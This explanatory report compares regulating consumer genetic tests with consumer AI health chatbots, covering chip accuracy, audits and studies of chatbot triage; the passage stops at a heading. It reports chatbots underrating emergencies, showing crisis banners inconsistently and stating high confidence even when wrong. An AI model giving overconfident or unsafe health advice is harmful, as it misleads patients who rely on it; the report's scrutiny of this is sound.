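# What regulating consumer genetic testing teaches about consumer-facing AI health advice

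## What are consumer genetic tests and health chatbots, and why compare them?

A consumer genetic test is a DNA test that a person buys without going through their own doctor. Companies began selling these tests for disease risk in 2007. The best known company, 23andMe in California, suspended its health reports after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent it a warning letter in 2013, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2025. A health chatbot is a conversational AI product that answers consumers' health questions, whether it was built for general use, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, or specifically for health.

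The comparison is useful because regulators have already had to decide what a genetic testing company must prove before it tells customers something about their own health, and what it may do with their data afterwards. Governments now face much the same decisions about chatbots, which have far more users and are harder to define.

### How a consumer genetic test works

The customer orders a kit, spits into a tube and posts it to a laboratory. The laboratory extracts DNA from the cells in the saliva, copies it many times, breaks it into fragments and washes them across a genotyping chip, which reads a preselected set of DNA positions instead of the whole sequence. Short synthetic strands of DNA cover the chip, each built to bind the fragment around one of those positions. When a fragment binds, an enzyme adds a single dyed building block that matches the DNA letter at that position, and a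 scanner reads the colour. Software then works out which two letters the customer has there, one from each parent.

A typical chip covers about half a million to a million of the roughly three billion positions in the human genome. Designers mostly pick positions where people commonly differ. This keeps the test cheap, but the chip can miss a harmful variant (a difference in the DNA letters) because it doesn't cover that position. A clear result for a gene therefore applies only to the few positions in that gene that the chip covers.

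The link between genetic variants and disease comes from published studies that compare thousands of people who have a disease with thousands who do not, and count how often each variant turns up in the two groups. The company chooses which studies to trust, starts from an average risk for people like the customer, and adjusts it up or down for each variant. It then puts the result in an online report. The risk report therefore depends on the company's editorial judgement as well as the laboratory reading, and that judgement can be wrong even when the reading is perfect.

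Such reports can express risk in relative or absolute terms, which leave quite different impressions. Suppose that 2 in 100 people without a certain variant get a disease in their lifetime, compared with 3 in 100 people with the variant. The variant then raises the risk by 50% in relative terms, but by only 1 percentage point in absolute terms.

Besides disease risk, consumer genetic tests can report carrier status and drug response. A carrier-status report shows whether a person has one copy of a variant that causes illness only in people with two copies, as with cystic fibrosis. Carriers are usually healthy, but if both parents are carriers, each child has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. A drug-response report covers variants that change how the body processes a medicine. For example, some people convert very little of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel into its active form.

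The disease-risk reports vary widely in importance. Most of the common variants change a person's risk only slightly, while harmful variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer several times over.

### What makes a result a good one

Geneticists and regulators judge tests by a small set of measures, and all of them carry over to chatbots, some more comfortably than others.

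| Measure | Meaning | In a genetic test | In chatbot advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Whether a test correctly measures what it sets out to measure | The chip reports the DNA letter that the customer really has | The chatbot picks the right cholesterol figure out of an uploaded lab report |
| Clinical validity | Whether the thing measured really predicts or indicates the disease | People with the variant do get the disease more often | The symptoms a user describes do point to the condition the chatbot names |
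| Clinical utility | Whether using the result leaves people better off | A woman with a BRCA variant has extra scans, and doctors catch a cancer early | A user with chest pain gets to hospital sooner than they otherwise would |
| Positive predictive value | The share of positive results that are true | Of customers whose report shows a variant, the share who have it | Of users whom the chatbot sends to an emergency department, the share who needed to go |

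Analytical validity applies least well to chatbots, since a chatbot measures nothing itself. The nearest equivalent is whether it correctly takes in the facts it receives.

Positive predictive value is the measure people most often misjudge, because it depends on how rare the variant or condition is. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a variant, and a chip always detects it but also wrongly reports it in 1 of every 1,000 people who lack it. If 10,000 people take the test, about 11 will test positive, 1 correctly and 10 falsely. The positive predictive value is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9%, even though the chip is right 99.9% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that warns users about a rare emergency.

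### Health chatbots in late 2026

A health chatbot runs on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which many products are built. The model is trained on an enormous amount of text and generates a new answer each time, based on the conversation. Some products also draw on selected medical sources, but the answers are usually not written in advance, so an editor can't check them before users see them.

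People were asking general assistants about their health well before anyone built a product for that purpose. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic followed with Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Both let users connect their medical records and fitness app data. Later that month Amazon gave a health chatbot to members of its primary care chain One Medical, and in March it announced that all its US customers would get it, Healthcare Dive reported. Microsoft opened a waiting list in March for Copilot Health, which Fortune (2026) described as a direct competitor to the OpenAI and Anthropic products. It has since offered a preview to American adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365.

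The newest entrant is Apple, which launched a health chatbot on 15 November as a research study. Apple plans to recruit 200,000 people in the United States and is using clinical AI from the start-up OpenEvidence, according to Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*. Participants can ask the study app personalised health questions. Apple wants to learn what makes users trust the answers, how good the answers are, whether people understand them, and what people then do about their health.

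The distinction between a general assistant and a health product has weakened. ChatGPT Health began as a separate space inside ChatGPT, open to a small group of testers. OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 70% of the testers' health conversations took place outside that space, because health questions came up while people were planning meals or looking for recipes. So when the company opened the feature to American adults on 23 July, it ended the separation. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, including one about where to eat. It will be hard to regulate the health product without also regulating the general assistant.

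Usage is very large, though companies measure it differently. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI's count of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week rose from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July. OpenAI was still giving the January number on 18 June, in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), so the two figures are better evidence that usage grew than of how fast it grew. Microsoft counts questions instead of people, and *Introducing Copilot Health* reports more than 50 million a day across the company's consumer products. By comparison, 23andMe gathered roughly 15 million customers between 2007 and its bankruptcy.

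Independent surveys give a firmer picture of the United States. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Similarly, a March poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 32% had used chatbots for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026).

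The reasons people gave Pew matter more for regulation than the total. A quarter of all American adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. That last use is a form of triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. Many people are using these products for something close to what the sellers disclaim. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, describes the feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Anthropic has a similar disclaimer.

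OpenAI's executives defend the product mainly on the grounds that many people cannot get good or timely care. The Pew figures only partly support this argument. Some 22% of adults turn to chatbots for health information because it costs little or nothing, but upper-income adults are more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots for health (48% against 28%). Users are mostly satisfied, and only 5% told Kikuchi and colleagues that the information was not too helpful or not at all helpful, but their satisfaction doesn't show that the information was accurate.

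### Who can act in the United States

The FDA can demand evidence before a company sells a medical device, which US law defines as a product (which can be software) intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices, including false health claims and broken privacy promises. The states license doctors and other health professionals, and can pass and enforce their own consumer protection and privacy laws. Since May 2025, for example, Utah has required disclosures from mental health chatbots and restricted what their makers can do with personal information.

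Other governments have different powers, and companies take those differences into account. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* reported that OpenAI's January launch excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where local rules require extra compliance work.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

| | Consumer genetic test | Health chatbot |
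|---|---|---|
| Doctor's part | None needed | None needed |
| Seller's usual description | Information, not diagnosis | Information, not diagnosis |
| Data the company holds | DNA results, often with survey answers | Conversations, and any records the user connects |
| Basis of the answer | A saliva sample | Whatever the user types or connects |
| Range of subjects | A closed list of conditions | Anything a user asks |
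| Stability | Fixed for a given DNA result until the company rewrites the report | Varies with the wording and with each model version |

Consumer genetic tests and health chatbots can both give people personal health information without a doctor. Medical websites don't involve a doctor either, but a site such as WebMD gives every visitor the same article, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out, while a chatbot connected to someone's records gives an answer about that person. The firm expects people to trust such answers more because they are personal. People have the same reason to trust a genetic report, which also carries the authority of a laboratory.

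Both businesses also hold sensitive data under rules they largely set themselves. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers healthcare providers and insurers but typically not consumer apps. OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on connected medical records or use them to target advertising, and it deletes synced records within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. Anything from those records that has already entered a conversation stays until the user deletes the conversation. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes such protections as voluntary and contractual.

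The differences mostly make a regulator's job harder. A company that sells reports on 40 conditions can submit evidence on all 40, and an examiner can read every sentence a customer might see. Nobody can list the questions that 300 million people will ask a chatbot in a week. OpenAI instead tests its models on a sample of realistic scenarios, scoring the answers against detailed criteria written by physicians, who also write the scenarios. How well the sample represents real use depends a good deal on the users. Someone who forgets to mention a symptom, or does not know that it matters, may get worse advice than if they had mentioned it, whereas a saliva sample does not depend on what the customer remembers to say. But a chatbot, unlike a printed result, can ask for the missing detail.

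Chatbots also change faster than genetic tests. A genetics company may revise a report when new studies appear, but it can compare the old and new texts side by side. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, had become better at recognising when a user may need urgent care and at explaining uncertainty. By late July paying users had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Default settings change too. At the July launch ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records, but since September the default for new connections has been a looser setting called "Allow low-risk actions". If a regulator gathered evidence in the spring, most users would no longer have the product it described by the autumn.

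## How were the genetic risk predictions shown to be unreliable?

Outside investigators found two problems. For common diseases, laboratories usually read the DNA correctly, but companies made conflicting predictions from the same readings. For rare, dangerous variants, the chips often misread the DNA. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could discover the conflicting predictions by buying two tests, but detecting the misreadings required a more accurate laboratory method.

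### Undercover purchases

Before the disease-risk companies opened, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, looked into "nutrigenetic" tests. These promised diet and lifestyle advice based on the customer's DNA. In *Nutrigenetic Testing*, Kutz (2006) told a Senate committee that his investigators had bought 14 tests from four websites for $89 to $395 each. They sent in 12 DNA samples from a nine-month-old girl and two from an unrelated 48-year-old man, but filled in the questionnaires as if the samples came from 14 different adults with various ages, weights and habits. They also sent in samples from a dog and a cat, which the laboratories couldn't process and returned.

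Investigators sent the girl's DNA nine times, under different invented lifestyles, to three of the websites, which turned out to be selling one company's test. If the advice depended on her DNA, all nine invented customers should have received the same advice. Instead, the advice matched their questionnaire answers. The invented smokers were told to stop smoking, and the invented non-smokers were told to keep avoiding it. One website also recommended a "personalized" supplement costing about $1,200 a year, but the ingredients were the same for the girl's DNA and the man's. Investigators found a similar multivitamin in a local drug store for about $35 a year.

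Kutz also found that two reports on the girl's DNA from the same website disagreed about whether she had a variant in a gene called eNOS. This laboratory error was a failure of analytical validity, since a competent laboratory should get the same answer each time. The more basic failure was one of clinical validity, because the experts the GAO consulted thought the evidence then available could not prove the tests' medical predictions.

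Congress asked the GAO to investigate again after companies with a much better reputation began selling disease-risk tests. *Time* magazine had named one company's test the 2008 invention of the year. *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (Kutz, 2010) describes this larger investigation, in which investigators bought ten tests from each of four companies for $299 to $999 apiece. Five donors each supplied two samples to every company, one with their true personal details and the other with a false age and medical history and, in most cases, a different ethnicity. The investigators compared the predictions for 15 diseases, then phoned the companies, posing as customers.

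When their true details were submitted, the donors received conflicting predictions for 9 to 12 of the 15 diseases. Some of these conflicts were mild, such as average versus below-average risk, but others ranged from below-average to above-average risk.

| Donor | Disease | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 37 | Leukaemia | Above average | Below average | Average | Not tested |
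| Woman, 41 | Restless leg syndrome | Below average | Above average | Not tested | Average |
| Man, 48 | Prostate cancer | Average | Average | Below average | Above average |
| Man, 48 | High blood pressure | Average | Below average | Above average | Not tested |

Some predictions also clashed with the donors' medical histories. One man had worn a pacemaker for 13 years to treat atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Two companies put his risk of it below average and the other two put it at average. Such mismatches are weaker evidence of unreliability than the conflicts between companies, because some people at low risk do get the disease, and all four companies stressed that their tests were not diagnostic.

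Most of the research behind the predictions covered only people of European ancestry. The invented profiles, unlike the true ones, showed how this limited the results for other customers. When one donor posed as an African American woman, a company gave her results based on her ethnicity for only 1 of the 15 diseases. Another company gave a supposedly Asian customer such results for 6. Both companies asked about ethnicity during the purchase, but neither clearly explained the limit before the customer paid.

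Sales staff often made worse claims than the websites did. An investigator asked whether an above-average risk of breast cancer meant that she would definitely get it, and a representative replied, "You'd be in the high risk of pretty much getting it." Staff at two companies told a caller she could secretly have her fiancé's DNA tested as a surprise for him, although both companies' websites required consent. Kutz's team contacted 15 companies in all and found deceptive or otherwise questionable marketing at 10 of them. Two claimed to predict which sports a child would excel in, and a salesman at another falsely claimed that the swimmer Michael Phelps used its supplements.

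Kutz described this as an account of what any consumer might observe, not a scientific study. Investigators picked the four testing companies partly because the media and scientific publications often cited them as credible, so the counts show disagreement among well-regarded sellers but don't measure the industry as a whole.

### Why companies disagreed about the same DNA

A smaller experiment had already shown that misread DNA could hardly explain how much the companies' predictions disagreed. In October 2009, the geneticist Pauline Ng, the genome scientist Craig Venter and two colleagues published a comparison of 23andMe and a rival, Navigenics, in *Nature*. They sent both companies DNA from five people and compared the predictions for 13 diseases. The companies read more than 99.7% of the variants the same way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning* (2009). Yet the genetics news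 site HUM-MOLGEN reported that their predictions matched for all five people on only four diseases, and that on seven diseases half or fewer of the predictions matched. Analytical validity looked good, at least for the chip as a whole, but clinical validity was in doubt.

Psoriasis, a skin condition, is the clearest example. 23andMe put one person's risk at four times the general public's, while Navigenics put the same person's risk only 25% above the general public's. The Los Angeles Times traced most of the gap to a single variant that had nearly tripled the risk in one study. 23andMe counted the variant, but Navigenics left it out because the study did not meet the company's scientific standards. The companies agreed about coeliac disease, a digestive disorder, because both counted a variant that raises the risk about sevenfold.

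In a joint reply, 23andMe and Navigenics accepted most of the recommendations from Ng and her colleagues. The two companies had been comparing their methods since July 2008. They and the Icelandic firm deCODE, which sold the deCODEme test, set out their calculations in *Personal Genomics and Industry Standards*. All three generally multiplied the average, or baseline, risk by a figure for each variant.

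Suppose two firms both give a customer a baseline risk of 10% and count a variant that multiplies the risk by 1.3. Firm A also counts a protective variant that multiplies it by 0.8. Firm B ignores that variant and counts another that multiplies the risk by 1.4.

- Firm A reports 10% × 1.3 × 0.8 = 10.4%.
- Firm B reports 10% × 1.3 × 1.4 = 18.2%.

Firm A estimates the customer's risk as roughly average and firm B as nearly double the average, although both laboratories read the DNA perfectly. Neither firm has necessarily made a mistake. It may be true that 10.4% of people with firm A's pair of variants get the disease and that 18.2% of people with firm B's pair do, and the customer belongs to both groups. A firm that counted all three variants would report 14.6%, and next year's research might change the figure again.

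The baseline matters just as much. If firm A had started from 15%, it would have reported 15.6% for the same variants. In 2008 the three companies identified baseline risk as the largest source of differences between their reports, and promised to agree on common figures where they could. When Kalf, Mihaescu and colleagues checked the companies' websites in January 2012 for *Variations in predicted risks in personal genome testing for common complex diseases* (2013), the baselines for prostate cancer and type 2 diabetes were close by then, but for coeliac disease deCODEme used 1%, 23andMe 0.12% and Navigenics 0.06%. This may be partly because the companies were counting different things, since screening the general population finds many cases that doctors have never diagnosed.

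The companies also used different formulas. deCODEme and Navigenics multiplied risks, whereas 23andMe multiplied odds (the chance of getting the disease divided by the chance of not getting it) and then converted the result back to a risk. The choice makes little difference for most customers, but it matters for those at very high risk. If a customer's baseline risk is 10% and their variants have a combined multiplier of 12, multiplying the risk gives an impossible 120%. Multiplying the odds changes them from 1 to 9 to 12 to 9, a risk of 57%. Kalf and colleagues found that deCODEme's method could produce a risk of 327% for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and that Navigenics' could produce one of 193%.

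Researchers simulated the DNA of 100,000 people and used three companies' methods to predict each person's risk of six diseases. They then sorted the predictions into decreased, typical and elevated risk. All three methods put the same person in the same category 89% of the time for coeliac disease but only 33.6% of the time for prostate cancer. For Crohn disease, an inflammation of the gut, 27% of the simulated people would have heard from one company that their risk was elevated and from another that it was decreased.

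Kalf and colleagues also estimated how well each test could separate people who would get a disease from people who would not. Their score is the chance that a random person who will get the disease has a higher predicted risk than a random person who won't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The companies' tests scored between 0.59 and 0.64 for type 2 diabetes and between 0.76 and 0.82 for macular degeneration. Even these modest scores depend on the simulation's generous assumption that the predicted risks were accurate, so that, for example, exactly 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% would get the disease. The simulation therefore only modelled clinical validity. Testing it directly would have required following real customers for years.

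Consumer companies have since moved towards polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants, sometimes more than a million. The idea is the same as in the early reports, but the scores draw on much larger studies. Kalf and colleagues presented their results as history (deCODEme and Navigenics had both left the market by the end of 2012), and nobody should apply their percentages to a score on sale in 2026. Predictions can still disagree for the same reasons, though, because the seller of a polygenic score still has to choose the variants, the baseline and the formula. A buyer would need to know whether people with a given predicted risk get the disease that often, and whether this holds for people of the buyer's own ancestry.

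### False alarms for rare variants

Ng's figure of 99.7% agreement was reassuring about the chip as a whole, but there could still be serious errors in the remaining 0.3%. On a chip that reads 500,000 positions, that is 1,500 positions. Most positions on a chip involve common variants with small effects, so overall accuracy is a very poor guide to accuracy on the few rare variants that might lead someone to have surgery.

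Many customers can see those rare variants in their raw data, the downloadable file of every letter the chip read. Companies warn that they have not validated this file for medical use, but other websites will interpret it, sometimes for a fee. In *Consuming Genomics*, Spector-Bagdady and Pike (2014) expected firms that supplied only raw data to remain unregulated.

In *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests*, Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues (2018) searched the 2014 to 2016 records of their employer, Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory in California. They found 49 patients whose doctors wanted a consumer test result confirmed. Ambry had re-tested the patients' DNA by sequencing, which reads every letter in a stretch of DNA. Of the 43 variant findings that the laboratory could confirm or reject, 17 (40%) were false. All but one of the false findings were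 in genes linked to cancer.

The 40% figure isn't an error rate for all consumer results, because it covers only findings that had worried someone enough to involve a doctor. The authors' employer also sells confirmatory tests, which is a possible conflict of interest. *Next-generation nephrology*, a 2025 review for kidney specialists, nevertheless repeats the figure as though 40% of all consumer results were false. Accuracy also differed between variants. Sequencing confirmed all 13 findings of three BRCA variants that are relatively common among Ashkenazi Jews, but eight findings of other BRCA variants were false.

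Tandy-Connor and colleagues also found mistakes of interpretation. Consumer companies or interpretation websites had labelled eight variants as raising the risk of disease, but Ambry considered seven harmless and the other of unknown significance. One supposedly risky BRCA2 variant, with a frequency of about 24% in population databases, was far too common to cause a rare hereditary cancer syndrome. Customers cannot tell a false finding, which is a failure of analytical validity, from a harmless variant with an alarming label, which is a failure of clinical validity.

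A much larger study, *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (Weedon, Jackson and colleagues, 2021), avoided the problem of worried patients by using the UK Biobank, a research project that holds DNA and health records from about 500,000 British volunteers. The project had both chip readings and sequencing for 49,908 of them, so the researchers could check the chip against sequencing, which they treated as correct. About 99% of the chip's positive readings were right for variants with a frequency above 1%, but only 16% were right for variants with a frequency below 0.001%.

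Chips are unreliable for rare variants because of how the software reads them. It plots the colour signals from thousands of people and looks for clusters, one for each possible pair of letters. The clusters are large and distinct for a common variant, but with a very rare one, almost everybody falls into a single cluster and a lone carrier appears as a stray dot, which looks much like experimental noise. Wright, West and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants*, had already examined 4,585 rare variants of possible medical importance on the UK Biobank's chip and could classify only 27% as high quality.

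Even a very accurate chip can be wrong about most of the people it flags for a rare variant. In the earlier example of a variant that 1 person in 10,000 carries, a chip that never missed a carrier still had a positive predictive value of only about 9%. Missing a few carriers hardly changes that figure. If the chip detects 99% of carriers (its sensitivity) and still correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity), a million tests give 99 true findings and about 1,000 false ones, so the positive predictive value is still about 9%. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 50%. False alarms also add up as a chip covers more variants. With 1,000 variants like this one, customers would get an average of one false alarm each, while only about one customer in ten would have a real finding.

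Weedon and colleagues found a similar result in consumer data. They examined 23andMe raw data from 21 people who had also had their DNA sequenced and had put both sets of data online. Twenty of the 21 had at least one false reading of a rare disease-causing variant. The group was small and made up of enthusiasts, but the errors come from the chip, not from who volunteers.

The UK Biobank's chips flagged harmful BRCA variants in 889 people, but sequencing confirmed only 37, a positive predictive value of 4.2%. The researchers also tested clinical validity by checking cancer records. People with a harmful variant confirmed by sequencing had about four times the usual odds of a BRCA-related cancer. People flagged by the chips had 1.31 times the usual odds, an increase small enough to be chance.

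The chip's manufacturer, Thermo Fisher, disputed part of this. Mizrahi-Man, Woehrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Novel genotyping algorithms for rare variants*, pointed out that the UK Biobank had used two chips and that Weedon's team had counted variants the main chip did not cover as ones it missed. They calculated that the main chip detected 94% of the BRCA carriers it could have detected, not 33%. The correction is persuasive, but it concerns missed carriers and does not change the number of false alarms. The 4.2% figure also needs some care, because an older chip, which the project had used for only 8% of these participants, produced 695 of the 852 false BRCA alarms. On the main chip, the positive predictive value was 16.9%.

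Thermo Fisher's team also tested new software that discards suspicious readings of rare variants. On the main chip, it removed 112 of the 157 false positives for BRCA variants without removing any true positives. This raised the positive predictive value to 41.6%, so more than half of the remaining positives were still false. Mizrahi-Man and colleagues themselves argue that nobody should give consumers raw results from research chips.

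These findings do not mean that 96% of the BRCA results in consumer reports were wrong. Weedon and colleagues note that many companies run extra checks, including sequencing, on the variants they choose to report, and 23andMe later had to prove the accuracy of its health reports to the FDA. The raw file does not go through these checks.

### How to audit a test from outside

These investigations left regulators with three methods, each of which reveals different faults. In an undercover purchase, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and varies one thing at a time. The GAO kept the DNA constant and changed the lifestyle it reported, which showed that the advice ignored the DNA. An undercover purchase needs no cooperation from the company, and it is the only one of the three methods that records what sales staff tell customers. But the samples are usually small, so they can prove that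 a fault exists without showing how common it is. Chatbots are much cheaper to test this way, because an auditor can present the same symptoms thousands of times under different invented identities.

An auditor can compare vendors by giving them the same input and looking for conflicting answers. Ng and her colleagues needed only five people to show that interpretation was the weak point. A conflict proves that customers can't rely on every answer, but it doesn't show which company is right. Agreement can also mislead. When all four companies told one of the GAO's donors that she had an increased risk of Alzheimer's disease, the GAO's experts said the consensus meant very little. Companies that rely on the same studies can make the same mistakes, and the same could be true of chatbots trained on much the same text.

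The most conclusive way to audit a product is to compare its results with a reference standard, a method known to be more accurate. Weedon and colleagues used this approach to quantify false positives. It also takes the most resources and requires a suitable standard. Sequencing can establish which DNA letters a person has at a given position, but checking a prediction of disease requires years of medical records. For much of the advice that chatbots give, the best available standard is a panel of doctors, who may disagree with one another.

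## How reliable is chatbot health advice when ordinary people use it?

Current AI models answer written medical cases very well, and on some tests they beat doctors. But a person asking for advice also has to describe the problem and then decide what to do with the answer. When researchers at Oxford tested this whole process, people who used a chatbot did no better than people who looked things up however they liked. The chatbots in that study date from 2024, and most of the evidence on newer ones comes from testing the models without ordinary users.

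### What the models know

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates several AI agents to ask questions, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the results, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

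The hard cases make the system look somewhat better than it should, because hospitals usually give such patients to specialists or teams, and the study included neither. This matters less for consumers, who would normally see a generalist first.

MAI-DxO is not a consumer product, but much of its accuracy came from its foundation models. It did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the models behind consumer chatbots probably have much of the same knowledge. A more serious limitation is that the cases were simulated, whereas real patients may forget details such as when their pain began. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the study did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, on a study of real patients.

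In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues used a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, to test three chatbots that people actually use (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). They entered 150 questions about breathing and lung problems on the chatbots' ordinary websites. Respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

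| Chatbot, July 2026 | Clinically acceptable answers | Emergencies given too little urgency | Same clinical advice when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 22% | 84.7% |

Only 50 of the questions described emergencies, so ChatGPT's 8% is four answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The researchers also chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions as a stress test, so the overall scores don't show how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer.

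### What people got out of them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots and users together. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

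Correct information went missing at each stage. The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with participants. Participants then named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

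Chatbot users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. The models were a large part of the problem, because even when given the full scenario they chose the right level only 56.3% of the time. A user who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The chatbots also made mistakes, such as focusing on a minor detail. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

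Participants also struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. On multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works for real people.

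The participants weren't ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. A person with real chest pain can notice things that no written scenario mentions and has a much stronger reason to read the answer carefully. They may also be frightened. It isn't obvious which way these differences bias the results.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

Two days after ChatGPT Health launched in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, mostly from Mount Sinai in New York, began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 60 short cases and submitted each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. The product, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department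 immediately.

ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies, the result that drew the most attention. It also overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that needed only home care, usually by recommending a doctor's appointment and never by sending the patient to an emergency department.

The 51.6% figure comes from just two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The team wrote each illness with and without test results, and the four resulting cases produced 64 answers. ChatGPT Health got 33 of them wrong, 28 of which concerned asthma. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, it missed none in 128 answers.

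Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original test made the chatbot pick a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people use these products. The researchers gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original wording. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to pick a letter for the rewritten cases, it was 21%.

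All of the free-text "misses" were classified as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. It seems harsh to count that advice as a missed emergency, but whether it would succeed seems to depend on what the patient does next.

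I'm wary of both headline figures. ChatGPT Health itself was unavailable in the critics' region, so they could not show that it would have done better in a normal conversation.

Their objection also concerns levels of care and doesn't address another of the original findings. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people who describe suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 such cases. For one 27-year-old man, it appeared in all 16 versions of his case but in none after the researchers added normal blood results.

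### Has the gap narrowed?

The models have improved, but nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with models from the second half of 2026. The July benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, which had no human users, suggests that newer chatbots judge urgency better than the 2024 models did, although the questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

Newer models may also be able to make up for what users leave out. *ELICITED* (August 2026), a benchmark that uses patient information from medical records, examines which questions models ask when acting as a triage clinician. Most of the models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, asked about a similar set of high-priority facts early. A live patient may still misunderstand the question or give a vague answer.

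The largest recent study with real users tested how well chatbots help people prepare for a medical appointment, an easier task than triage. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions that led people through the preparation in set steps. Clinicians rated the structured versions as more comprehensive and equally safe, and more of the people who used them felt prepared. This is good evidence that the design of the conversation matters. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

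Feeling prepared is also weak evidence of good advice. In a small comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated the better chatbot clearly above the weaker ones, while ten laypeople rated them all favourably. A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help users much either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated the urgency of an emergency.

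### What a 10% error rate means

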